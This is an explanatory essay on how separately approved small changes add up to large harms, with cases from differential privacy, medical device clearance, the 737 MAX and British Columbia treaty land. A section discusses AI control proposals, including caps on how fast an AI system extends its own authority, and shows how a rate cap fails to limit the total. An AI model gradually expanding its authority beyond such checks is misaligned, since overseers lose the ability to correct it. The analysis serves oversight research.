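Adding up the effects of single changes can give the wrong total when the changes interact. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system suspend payments when a claimant misses a deadline. Caseworkers read every appeal within two days, so wrongful suspensions are short. Separately, the office lets the system sort appeals by urgency. If caseworkers still decided all suspensions, few appeals would be urgent and a bad ranking would do little harm. With both changes, the system could wrongly suspend a payment and then rank the appeal too low for a caseworker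 to read it quickly.

With both changes in place, a claimant whose handwritten doctor's letter is misread by the system loses the payment and then goes to the bottom of the appeals queue for the same reason. An assessor who tested each change separately against the original office would find two small harms that add up to a small total.

Privacy research has studied this kind of effect closely. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and can see how many employees are being treated for cancer. The employer learns nothing about any one person from a single count. But if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated for cancer. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives a similar example.

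*Data Protection's Composition Problem* (Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers used only the Census Bureau's published tables from the 2010 US census to reconstruct exactly the sex, age, race, ethnicity and home block of 46% of the population. They then used commercial databases to put names to 138 million records and confirmed that 52 million of these, or 17% of the population, were correct. The bureau's previous test of this kind had put the re-identification rate at 0.0038%. The attack required no breach of the bureau's security or publication policy, because each published table narrowed down what the underlying records could be.

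The benefits office can test itself as a whole after each change and compare the result with the office as it was before the first change. Forty changes take forty tests, and each test includes all interactions among the changes made so far. The office can't test every combination of changes, because forty changes form 780 pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

Such tests still leave out systems elsewhere. In the hospital example, an improved risk score disrupted another vendor's alarms. Paz notes more generally that a model rated low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a wider decision pipeline. Someone has to decide how much of that pipeline to test.

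### Many actors, each within its limit

Several offices can each respect a sensible fixed limit and still create a shared problem. Suppose thirty benefits offices each need twenty trained caseworkers to decide claims by hand if their AI system fails. A regulator lets each office keep only twelve, because an office can borrow eight from its neighbours. This works if one office's system fails. But if all thirty use the same vendor and its service goes down, the region needs 600 caseworkers and has only 360, even though every office has followed the rule.

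The economist Alfred Kahn called this kind of result "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people took cars, buses or planes when they could and counted on the train when they couldn't. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay. They had chosen how to travel one trip at a time, but the railway had to decide whether to keep the whole service. Kahn argued that people who each make a small choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

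Unplanned totals are not always bad, however. To judge whether this one was, Kahn asked whether the travellers would have pledged more to keep the service than they actually spent on tickets. He thought they would have, but his evidence was introspection.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to land. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of conversions of small tracts. Nobody planned this, and Odum thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. That too is a guess, but his explanation, that no authority ever considered how much marsh to keep, doesn't depend on it. He adds that higher authorities often leave decisions to lower levels by default, so creating a national agency doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider the question.

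Fluitt and colleagues see the same pattern in data protection law, which mostly regulates individual data processors and does little to address their combined risk.

### A permission rule with a memory

It would be wrong to conclude that separate approvals can never control a total. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about people, and it does exactly this. The holder of the data adds random noise to each answer, so that no single person's record has much effect on it. More precisely, if x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, then for every possible answer y

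Pr[answer y from x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer y from x′].

The number ε (epsilon) is the query's privacy loss. A small ε means an observer can hardly tell from the answer whether the record was in the dataset.

These losses add up. If the noise in k answers is independent, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of the individual probabilities. The factors of e^ε therefore multiply to e^(kε), so the total loss from k queries is at most kε. With a total budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per query, the data holder can allow ten queries and must refuse the eleventh, even if it is no more revealing than the first.

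The employer's trick fails here too, because each count has its own noise, which makes the difference between two counts too noisy to reveal a diagnosis. Steinke proves that the total cannot be smaller than kε in the worst case. But the worst case is very rare. In Steinke's example, it requires the noise in all k answers to go in the same direction, which has a probability of 1 in 2^k.

Accepting a small probability δ that the loss exceeds the bound therefore gives a much lower total. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state a version of this "advanced" bound for k queries with the same ε:

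total loss ≤ kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 10,000 queries with ε = 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, simple addition gives 100, while this bound gives about 6.3.

Rogers and colleagues study a harder case, in which the analyst decides after each answer whether to continue and how much privacy loss to allow next. The benefits office works the same way, since nobody fixes the number and size of its changes in advance. They distinguish a privacy odometer, which reports an upper bound on the loss so far, from a privacy filter, which cuts off access before the loss exceeds a set budget. A filter is in effect a permission regime that keeps a running total. They prove that simple addition remains valid for both, while the advanced formula can give wrong answers when applied directly to the amounts allowed so far. They construct a replacement filter with a similar bound, but show that an odometer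 sometimes can't do as well.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have successfully deployed differential privacy. So the weakness in the forty approvals comes from using checks that don't account for earlier approvals, and checks don't have to work that way.

This counterexample proves only a limited point, because researchers designed ε so that the losses from any combination of queries would stay within a calculable bound. Most measures lack this property. An older privacy standard, k-anonymity, requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Fluitt and colleagues point out that two 100-anonymous releases may together fail to be even 2-anonymous. None of the AI rules described so far rests on a theorem like the one for ε. An office can keep a running total of its AI system's authority, but it has no proof that the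 total limits the harm.

### Four conditions for catching accumulation

A check can detect accumulated risk if it keeps a running total, uses a fixed baseline, measures the right variable and covers all contributors. If it doesn't meet all four conditions, a harmful total can pass.

Without a running total, the data holder would keep allowing queries at 0.1 each indefinitely. Keeping track is easy for a quantity like the unreviewed share, because today's share already reflects every past change and the checker only has to subtract the starting value. Past harms have to be recorded and added up, because a three-day delay last March has no effect on this month's figures even though the claimant still suffered it.

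Apple's early use of differential privacy shows why the baseline has to stay fixed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, decompiled the software and watched it run. Each item a Mac sent to Apple had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, which the software deducted from a budget. But the software topped up the budget every day and carried over any unused amount. The settings allowed a loss of up to 16 per day across four features, or 5,840 a year. One feature didn't seem to be active on Macs yet, which would make the real maximum there 6 per day, or 2,190 a year.

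These are upper limits, and Apple attached no user identifiers to the reports, which may have reduced the practical risk. Still, a daily allowance does not limit the lifetime total. Tang and colleagues also found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

Choosing the right variable is difficult because a total can be correct and still fail to measure the risk. Fluitt and colleagues give the example of a bed, a desk and a dresser that together cover 54 square feet but may not fit in a 70-square-foot bedroom. Similarly, two medical databases without names still contain no names when combined, but the combination may identify patients. The total computing power counted under California's SB 53 does not show whether a benefits office can still do its work by hand.

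Even ε covers only the risk to individuals from computations on their data. As Fluitt and colleagues note, cameras that are each useful only for speeding tickets can together form a national surveillance network, and a budget for individual privacy loss doesn't address that risk.

Covering all contributors means counting every source that can change the total. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for measuring online advertising with differential privacy, does this for websites that have no reason to trust each other. It keeps a privacy budget for each site and a global budget for all of them. Before releasing a report, it checks every budget that the report would draw on. If any of them is too low, the site receives a blank report and no budget is reduced. A site can therefore be well within its own budget and still receive a blank report because other sites have used up the global one. For the thirty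 benefits offices, the equivalent would be a regional minimum of trained caseworkers alongside the minimum for each office.

Some events that add to a harmful total are not decisions, so nobody submits them for approval. An office that only adds up its approved changes will miss a caseworker's retirement, for example, and overestimate how many people can still do the job. It has to count the caseworkers themselves on a schedule, because there may be no proposal to prompt the count.

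A check with all four properties has drawbacks. Someone must set the limit, which can't be derived mathematically; Tang and colleagues note that theorists usually treat the choice of ε as a social one. A total limit also forces the office to choose between changes. If it uses its 5 points on five conveniences, it must refuse a sixth change that might have been worth more than all five, unless it reverses one of them. Steinke describes the same trade-off in privacy budgets, where making one answer more accurate leaves less for the rest. Other fields accept this trade-off, including radiation protection, which has dose limits. Real shares also fluctuate from month to month, so the limit has to be combined with statistical tools such as control charts.

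### Does a slow risk leave time for correction?

An objector could accept all this and still see no need for a total limit. Davidson argued, in discussing gradual disempowerment, that slow risks give people time to understand and respond. If the share of unreviewed decisions takes more than three years to reach 46%, the office has three years to notice and reverse the increase, and by then it will know much more than it does today.

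Cumulative harm can be corrected only if someone notices it in time. Suppose the office makes one change of 0.9 points a month. The last caseworkers who can decide claims by hand will leave after 30 months, and they need 12 months to train successors, so training must start by month 18. A limit of 5 points on the total change would be exceeded in month 6, leaving a year to decide what to do. A limit of 1 point per change would never be exceeded, however long the changes continued.

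Slower growth gives the office more time to decide only if the caseworkers also leave more slowly. If the share rises by only 0.45 points a month, the total limit triggers a warning at the twelfth change, in month 12. If the caseworkers also leave half as fast, the last ones go in month 60 and training can start as late as month 48, so the office has three years to decide instead of one. But if they still leave by month 30 because they reach retirement age then, training must start by month 18. The office then has only six months, because the warning comes later and the deadline hasn't moved.

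Going back also tends to get harder over time. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation adapts to a system once it is part of daily work: managers cut staff, procedures for exceptions fall out of use, and other software comes to depend on machine-made inputs. In their model, this adaptation grows each period in proportion to the share of tasks the system handles. If the share of unreviewed decisions in the benefits office stands in for that share, the office adapts about twice as much in the second twenty months as in the first twenty. The model assumes this proportionality, but any model in which heavier use leads to faster adaptation would give a similar pattern.

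Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, likewise argues that a measure that would work early may fail once such structures have hardened. Paz's data concern engineering students, for whom missing one course can delay a whole sequence of later ones, so they offer only an analogy for AI. Odum's example of the Florida Everglades is more relevant. People added canals, roads, wells and retirement villages one at a time over many years, slowly enough for anyone to see. By 1982, Odum was still unsure how the damage could be reversed.

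The objection is right about changes that stay easy to undo. If the office has lowered a confidence setting from 95% to 90%, it can restore the old value in minutes, so requiring a long assessment before the change would be wasteful. This suggests reserving the strict rules for irreversible steps. Shu and Wei make a similar proposal, in which AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources, and outsiders cap how fast a system can extend its own authority. They offer a theorem that humans keep control under these conditions.

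Their cap on self-expansion has the same flaw as the 1-point rule. It limits how fast a system gains authority, but they treat it in their proof as a limit on the total. If authority starts at S and may grow by ε a year (here ε is a growth rate, not a privacy loss), it can reach S + εt after t years, which exceeds any fixed level if t is large enough. External reviewers could stop the growth only if they compare the system with its starting point.

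The ban on irreversible decisions has a similar gap because it applies to each decision separately. The office might be able to undo any one of its forty changes within a week, so none would count as irreversible, but it can't undo all forty after the last trained caseworker has left.

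## Case reports from medical devices, aviation and land permits

The forty changes in the benefits office are an invented example. In three real cases, officials approved a series of steps that each seemed acceptable. The results were a hip implant that failed early, an airliner model that crashed twice, and a First Nation's territory with little undisturbed land left. Detailed records of each case show what officials compared each step with.

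### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In the United States, most medical devices of moderate risk go on sale after 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device, and the chain can go back to devices sold before the current system began in 1976. This is a moving baseline, and the EU Code of Practice's test for "similarly safe or safer" AI models has much the same form.

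Congress intended the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data, but it let older types of high-risk device use 510(k) until the FDA had written rules for them. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a timetable. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, counted 19 types that were still using the exception at the end of 2012. One was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup.

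The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 after an 86-day review, without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its predicates, the earlier devices used to support clearance, back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups. The last step looked small in the clearance file, which Innolitics reproduces. DePuy listed seven predicates and wrote that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes".

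The ASR XL hip combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal-on-metal joint and a very large ball. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some of the predicates for the large ball came from partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup. Each comparison may have been reasonable for its own feature, but none showed how the features would behave together.

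The metal-on-metal line led back to three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. A fixed baseline alone would not have helped, because comparing the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar would have held the new hip to the standard of one that had already failed. The comparison has to be with something known to work, such as the conventional hips surgeons were using at the time.

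Joint registries, which record every implant and every repeat operation, made that comparison. In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, the Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery for the ASR hip. Between nine months and a year after the operation, ASR patients needed repeat surgery at about 2.6 times the rate of patients with conventional hips, and the gap later widened. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

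DePuy said at the time of the recall that earlier evaluations had shown the hip "performing in line with other devices in its class" (MedCity News, 2010). If the class meant other metal-on-metal hips, this comparison, like the clearance, could not reveal a problem that the whole class shared.

The hip is a less clear example of cumulative risk than its long line of predecessors suggests. The 2008 submission added balls of 57 to 63 millimetres to a range of 39 to 55 millimetres that the FDA had already cleared. But DePuy said in 2010 that the risk was highest with balls smaller than 50 millimetres, which were all older sizes. A study in The Lancet, reported by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, found the opposite pattern in metal-on-metal hips in general, with the failure rate rising by about 2% for each extra millimetre. If DePuy was right about its own hip, a stricter examination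 of the new sizes would have missed the riskiest ones, which were already on the market.

The FDA eventually closed the exception for this type of hip by requiring manufacturers to apply for premarket approval by 18 May 2016, 26 years after Congress had asked for a timetable. Other devices still have long chains of predecessors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, though one mesh had 165.

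### The same chains among AI devices

AI devices go through the same system. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counts 1,247 of them on the FDA's list in December 2025, about 94% of which had 510(k) clearance. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a line of devices adds four or five generations in a decade.

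About a third of these predicates (50 of 141) did not use machine learning. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) also found that, in the earlier period from 2019 to 2021, more than a third of cleared AI devices descended directly from devices without AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers software for intensive care, found that devices typically differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as a new model, extra input data or the exclusion of children. But three devices had predicates intended for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

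None of these studies shows that a chain of AI devices has ended in a dangerous one. The FDA classed every AI device it authorised in 2024 as moderate risk, so none of them used the exception that let the hip implant through review. The available evidence on failures concerns missing clinical validation. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes an earlier study in which AI devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls per device than those with it. Manufacturers can skip this validation partly because they can point to a predicate, but the earlier study did not test whether longer chains led to more recalls.

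In its 2017 guidance on modified devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version of a device already on sale with the one in their most recent clearance and to consider the combined effect of all the changes since then. For example, a company that has changed its stroke-detection software five times since clearance and plans a sixth change would have to consider whether all six together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it would need a new clearance. The EU AI Act has no equally clear instruction.

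However, the manufacturer makes this judgement itself and normally just files a note. The baseline also moves forward each time the FDA clears a new version, so the rule limits accumulated changes only between clearances.

A manufacturer can also have changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer intends to make to its AI model, how it will test each one and what effects it expects. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* dates the final guidance for AI devices to 2024, and the FDA reissued it in 2025. The same paper, from early 2026, describes the FDA's wider guidance on the life cycle of AI devices as still in draft.

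The 2022 law usefully guards against chains. If a later device uses one of these devices as its predicate, the FDA may compare the later device only with the version originally cleared, before any updates under the plan. The guidance also asks the manufacturer to compare the modified device with the unmodified one and to discuss the combined effect of all planned changes. As written, these provisions come closer to a fixed baseline than anything else in the 510(k) system. But Almarie and colleagues found a plan for only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, and their survey does not cover how the updated products performed.

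### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can often have the old certificate amended. Under the American Changed Product Rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the changed parts and any parts the change affects, normally against the latest safety standards. Older standards can continue to apply to everything else. They can also apply to a changed part if the latest standard would be impractical or add little safety.

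The FAA certified the 737 MAX in this way in March 2017, as the fourth generation of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Some of the standards it applied dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012 and some from the years between. The MAX had new engines, structural changes to carry them, new wingtips and a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

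MCAS changed during the five years of certification work. Boeing first designed it for tightening turns at high speed, then later modified the software to work at low speed as well, where the nose tended to pitch up. The most detailed account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In a covering letter, the team's chair says MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

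Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessment as it expanded MCAS, and none of the documents it submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. A draft of the crew manual described MCAS, but the final version left it out. The FAA board that evaluates pilot training therefore didn't fully know about the function and couldn't judge what pilots needed to learn. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would immediately correct an unwanted movement by adjusting the trim, but the crews on the two accident flights did not respond that way.

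The reviewers found that the Changed Product Rule process had been followed. They judged it effective for "discrete changes" but said it did not adequately address cumulative effects, the interaction of systems or human factors. An applicant could limit its analysis to what had changed and the areas nearby, and nobody had to analyse all interactions across the aircraft.

The combined effect became visible through accidents. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and the model kept flying. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and three days later the FAA grounded the model in the United States. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

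Accumulation explains only part of the MCAS failure. The first safety issue in the FAA's review is that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the airflow. A careful reviewer could have found that fault without knowing the aircraft's history. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reports that too few FAA specialists were involved and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The case does fit the pattern of cumulative risk in that MCAS became more powerful in steps while people kept relying on assumptions from an earlier stage.

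Members of the review recommended that the FAA evaluate every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective". They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate. Such criteria would end some chains of amendments, whereas better review would only improve each amendment.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and keep that information up to date. The act also ordered the FAA to re-examine how it amends type certificates. In 2024 the FAA issued a rule that sets more consistent standards for analysing system failures in large aircraft. These reforms would probably have brought the growth of MCAS to the FAA's attention,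 but none of them limits how often a manufacturer may amend an old design.

### Treaty land in British Columbia

The third case concerns land in north-eastern British Columbia. The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, fish and trap, but it also lets the government "take up" land for purposes such as mining and lumbering. Over several decades, the province authorised wells, roads, pipelines and logging in Blueberry's territory through separate decisions. Blueberry sued over the combined effect of these decisions. *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the judgment of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, describes in detail how the decisions worked.

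An oil or gas project needed approval from two bodies. A ministry sold the underground rights, and its officials said that a sale could not infringe treaty rights because the buyer still needed a permit to do anything on the surface. The Oil and Gas Commission issued those permits. Blueberry argued that the commission took the sale as a sign that the government had already approved development in the area. The judge found that each department told Blueberry to take its concerns to someone else, and compared the situation to the novel *Catch-22*.

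Companies also applied for approval of projects one part at a time. A company could apply for one well and mention that others might follow. The commission held a full consultation on the first well and treated the later ones as "information only". In 2016 a company applied for a well site, an access road and an excavation pit, although it was planning to build a gas-processing plant there. A consultant's report for the application found no sign that the project would add to cumulative effects on the listed resources.

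The commission did keep a running total. In its Area Based Analysis, it added the disturbance a proposed project would cause to the existing industrial disturbance and compared the sum with a set of thresholds. The threshold for old forest was 17%, the bottom of a natural range of 17% to 33%. But the commission averaged old forest over about eight million hectares, more than twice the area of Blueberry's claim, so companies could have cut down every old tree in the claim area without crossing the threshold. One watershed had only about 1% old forest left, and the tool still rated it as normal.

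The tool also left out private land, most effects of forestry and the wider zone around each site that animals avoid. Crossing a threshold led only to more information-gathering and another review, and the judge found no "hard stop" that required the commission to refuse a project. The commission had a running total and a reference point in nature, but it measured over the wrong area and left out important contributors.

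Blueberry's members noticed the damage long before the tool detected it. They had to travel further to find moose, and one man returned to his family's trapline to find it almost entirely cleared of trees. The judge found that the province had known of the members' concerns for at least a decade. By 2016, 73% of the claim area was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and by 2018 the figure was 85%. Less than 14% was still intact forest landscape. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* adds that 84% to 91% was within 500 metres of a disturbance. The 2016 and 2018 figures come from separate studies, so some of the rise between them may reflect different methods.

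The province listed many places where members still hunted and fished. The judge replied that the law doesn't require Indigenous people to give up trying before they can claim an infringement. In June 2021 the court ruled that the province had breached the treaty by allowing development on this scale without assessing its cumulative effects. Earlier cases had concerned single authorisations or particular laws. *Counting Straws* (Olszynski, 2023) calls the decision ground-breaking.

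The court barred the province from authorising further activities that would add to the infringement, but suspended the order for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal. An agreement of January 2023 limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year in the claim area. The province also promised to provide 200 million Canadian dollars for restoring land, to protect some of the most important areas and to reduce logging.

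The cap is a hard limit, but like Apple's daily privacy budget, it limits the rate and not the total. At the maximum rate, companies would disturb another 7,500 hectares in ten years, so the outcome depends on how much land the restoration fund restores. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* describes the arrangement's effectiveness as an open question and notes that Indigenous groups elsewhere in Canada have brought almost identical claims.

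### The American duty to add up environmental effects

The United States long had a general rule against the kind of mistake British Columbia made. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to include cumulative impacts, which could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency considering a new road therefore had to account for the roads, mines and dams already there, whoever had built them, and any others it could reasonably expect.

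The duty has changed several times since 2020, when the first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impacts. The Biden administration restored the definition in 2022, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality revoked all of its regulations under the act. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the revocation final in January 2026. The main reason given is that President Trump had withdrawn the 1977 order on which the regulations rested, and the council doubts that it can bind other agencies without that order. Supporters of the change told the council that opponents of development had used the process to delay infrastructure.

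In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed the duty in a case about a proposed crude oil railway in Utah. It held that an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells that the railway might serve, and told courts to show agencies "substantial deference". Agencies now write their own procedures. The Interior Department's February 2026 rule no longer requires analysis of cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The act still requires agencies to consider foreseeable effects, so an agency can choose to assess cumulative impacts, but no government-wide regulation now requires it to.

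Like the tool in British Columbia, even the old duty didn't prescribe an outcome, because the act only requires agencies to consider environmental effects. An agency could add up the damage correctly, publish the total and approve the project anyway. The duty at least gave opponents a figure to use in court and in public debate, whereas Blueberry had to litigate for years to get one.

### How often do such chains fail?

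Case reports can't answer this question, because investigators chose these cases after something had gone wrong. The FDA's database held 125,678 devices with 510(k) clearance in December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, and the history of one hip implant doesn't show how many of the others have a similar problem.

Defenders of 510(k) start from such totals. The law professor Ralph Hall studied the years 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would condemn the whole system over one device, but recalls are a poor measure of slow harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) lists the hip recall as class II, the middle category, so even this device would be a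 success if only class I recalls counted as failures.

A practical argument for 510(k) is that it is faster. In 2024 the median AI device took 151 days to get through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device without a predicate. If every improvement needed the longer review, manufacturers might leave known faults in place. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes a dispute among critics over whether relying on predicates is wrong in principle or only for high-risk and technologically complex devices. The hip implant case better supports the narrower criticism, because Congress had never meant such implants to keep using the 510(k) route.

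Amended certification also has a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's process with a major part in making airliners very safe, with a worldwide average over five years of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Earlier generations of the 737 were also amendments of the 1967 design. A special committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that treating the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. That is plausible, because a review of a new type could also have overlooked MCAS if the FAA had received the same incomplete documents. However, the average for all airliners can stay low while the risk in one old design rises, and the MAX had been in service for less than 18 months when the first one crashed.

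Case reports can also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The hip implant became notorious because Australia and Britain had registries of joint replacements. Ardaugh and colleagues thought an American registry endorsed by the FDA would be valuable. Investigators examine every airliner crash, and Blueberry's members knew their land well enough to see what had changed. Few benefits offices have anything comparable, so a slow failure there may never appear in a case report.

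## How reviewers and auditors respond to gradual change

The officials who approved the hip implant, the 737 MAX and the wells in Blueberry's territory worked under rules that let them judge one step at a time, so we can't tell from these cases whether people would notice a gradual change if it was their job to look for one. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory, where they can show two groups the same exaggeration and vary only how quickly it builds up.

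### Gradual and sudden exaggeration

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people, mostly students, to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in a pictured jar. Each jar held about $10 in pennies. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached the same $14 in round 11.

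From then on, everyone saw the same estimates, which were about 40% too high. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, while those who had seen the jump approved 24%. The contrast was sharpest in round 11, when the approval rates were 26% and 3%. A second experiment with 74 people gave a similar result, with approval rates of 43% and 12%.

The gradual condition closely resembles the benefits office's series of small changes. Each estimate was only 3% to 4% higher than the one before, but by the fourth round the estimate was 12% above the true amount and outside the limit in the signed statement. That limit gave participants a fixed baseline in principle, but they had to apply it by eye, helped only by a few practice pictures with the true amounts.

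Approvers may have noticed the exaggeration and approved it anyway. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved and had a one in ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. For a $14 estimate, they would earn 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so they could knowingly approve it without expecting to lose money. In the second experiment, participants later gave their own estimates and earned money only if they were within 10%. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual rise had shifted their idea of the right amount a little, but it was still well below $14.

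Bazerman, one of the two authors, no longer stands by these findings. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes evidence of fraud in research behind a different article, from 2012. Gino denies wrongdoing. The 52% and 24% are no longer good evidence that the pace of change affects reviewers, though the failed replication doesn't prove that it has no effect.

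Studies disagree on whether people cheat more when the temptation grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports on four other experiments with conflicting results. Both sets of experiments studied the person tempted to cheat, who in the benefits office would be the manager proposing each change, but a compliance check depends on the person reviewing it.

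### How a reviewer's standard shifts

There is better evidence that people's standards depend on the cases they have recently seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, this share fell in steps from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

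The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces looked threatening. In another experiment, participants played members of a research ethics board and read 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, or instructed them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

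These results suggest that reviewers become stricter as serious problems become rare, which would mean more false alarms. Cumulative risk usually involves the opposite change, with doubtful cases becoming more common. Levari and colleagues tested this kind of change in only one experiment, with 22 students and coloured dots. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If the same is true of compliance work, reviewers who see more and more doubtful proposals will become more likely to let them through. But compliance review is very different from judging dots, and a reviewer with a written rule can compare each proposal with the rule as well as with the last few hundred cases.

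Another experiment compared a gradual fall in the share of blue dots with a sudden one. The students' standards shifted about equally in both. With only 37 students in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers miss a change because it is slow. The mix of recent cases seems to matter more than the speed of the change. A reviewer may therefore also get used to a large, sudden change if it goes uncorrected for long enough.

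Other researchers replicated the colour result in two experiments, reported in the conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. However, Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect appears when people judge women's body size but not men's. They also describe a follow-up study in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples.

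This suggests that clear examples help reviewers keep their standard steady. For instance, a supervisor in the benefits office could add ten old files with known errors to each month's reviews. If caseworkers flagged eight of them in the first year and only five in the third, their standard or their skill would have declined.

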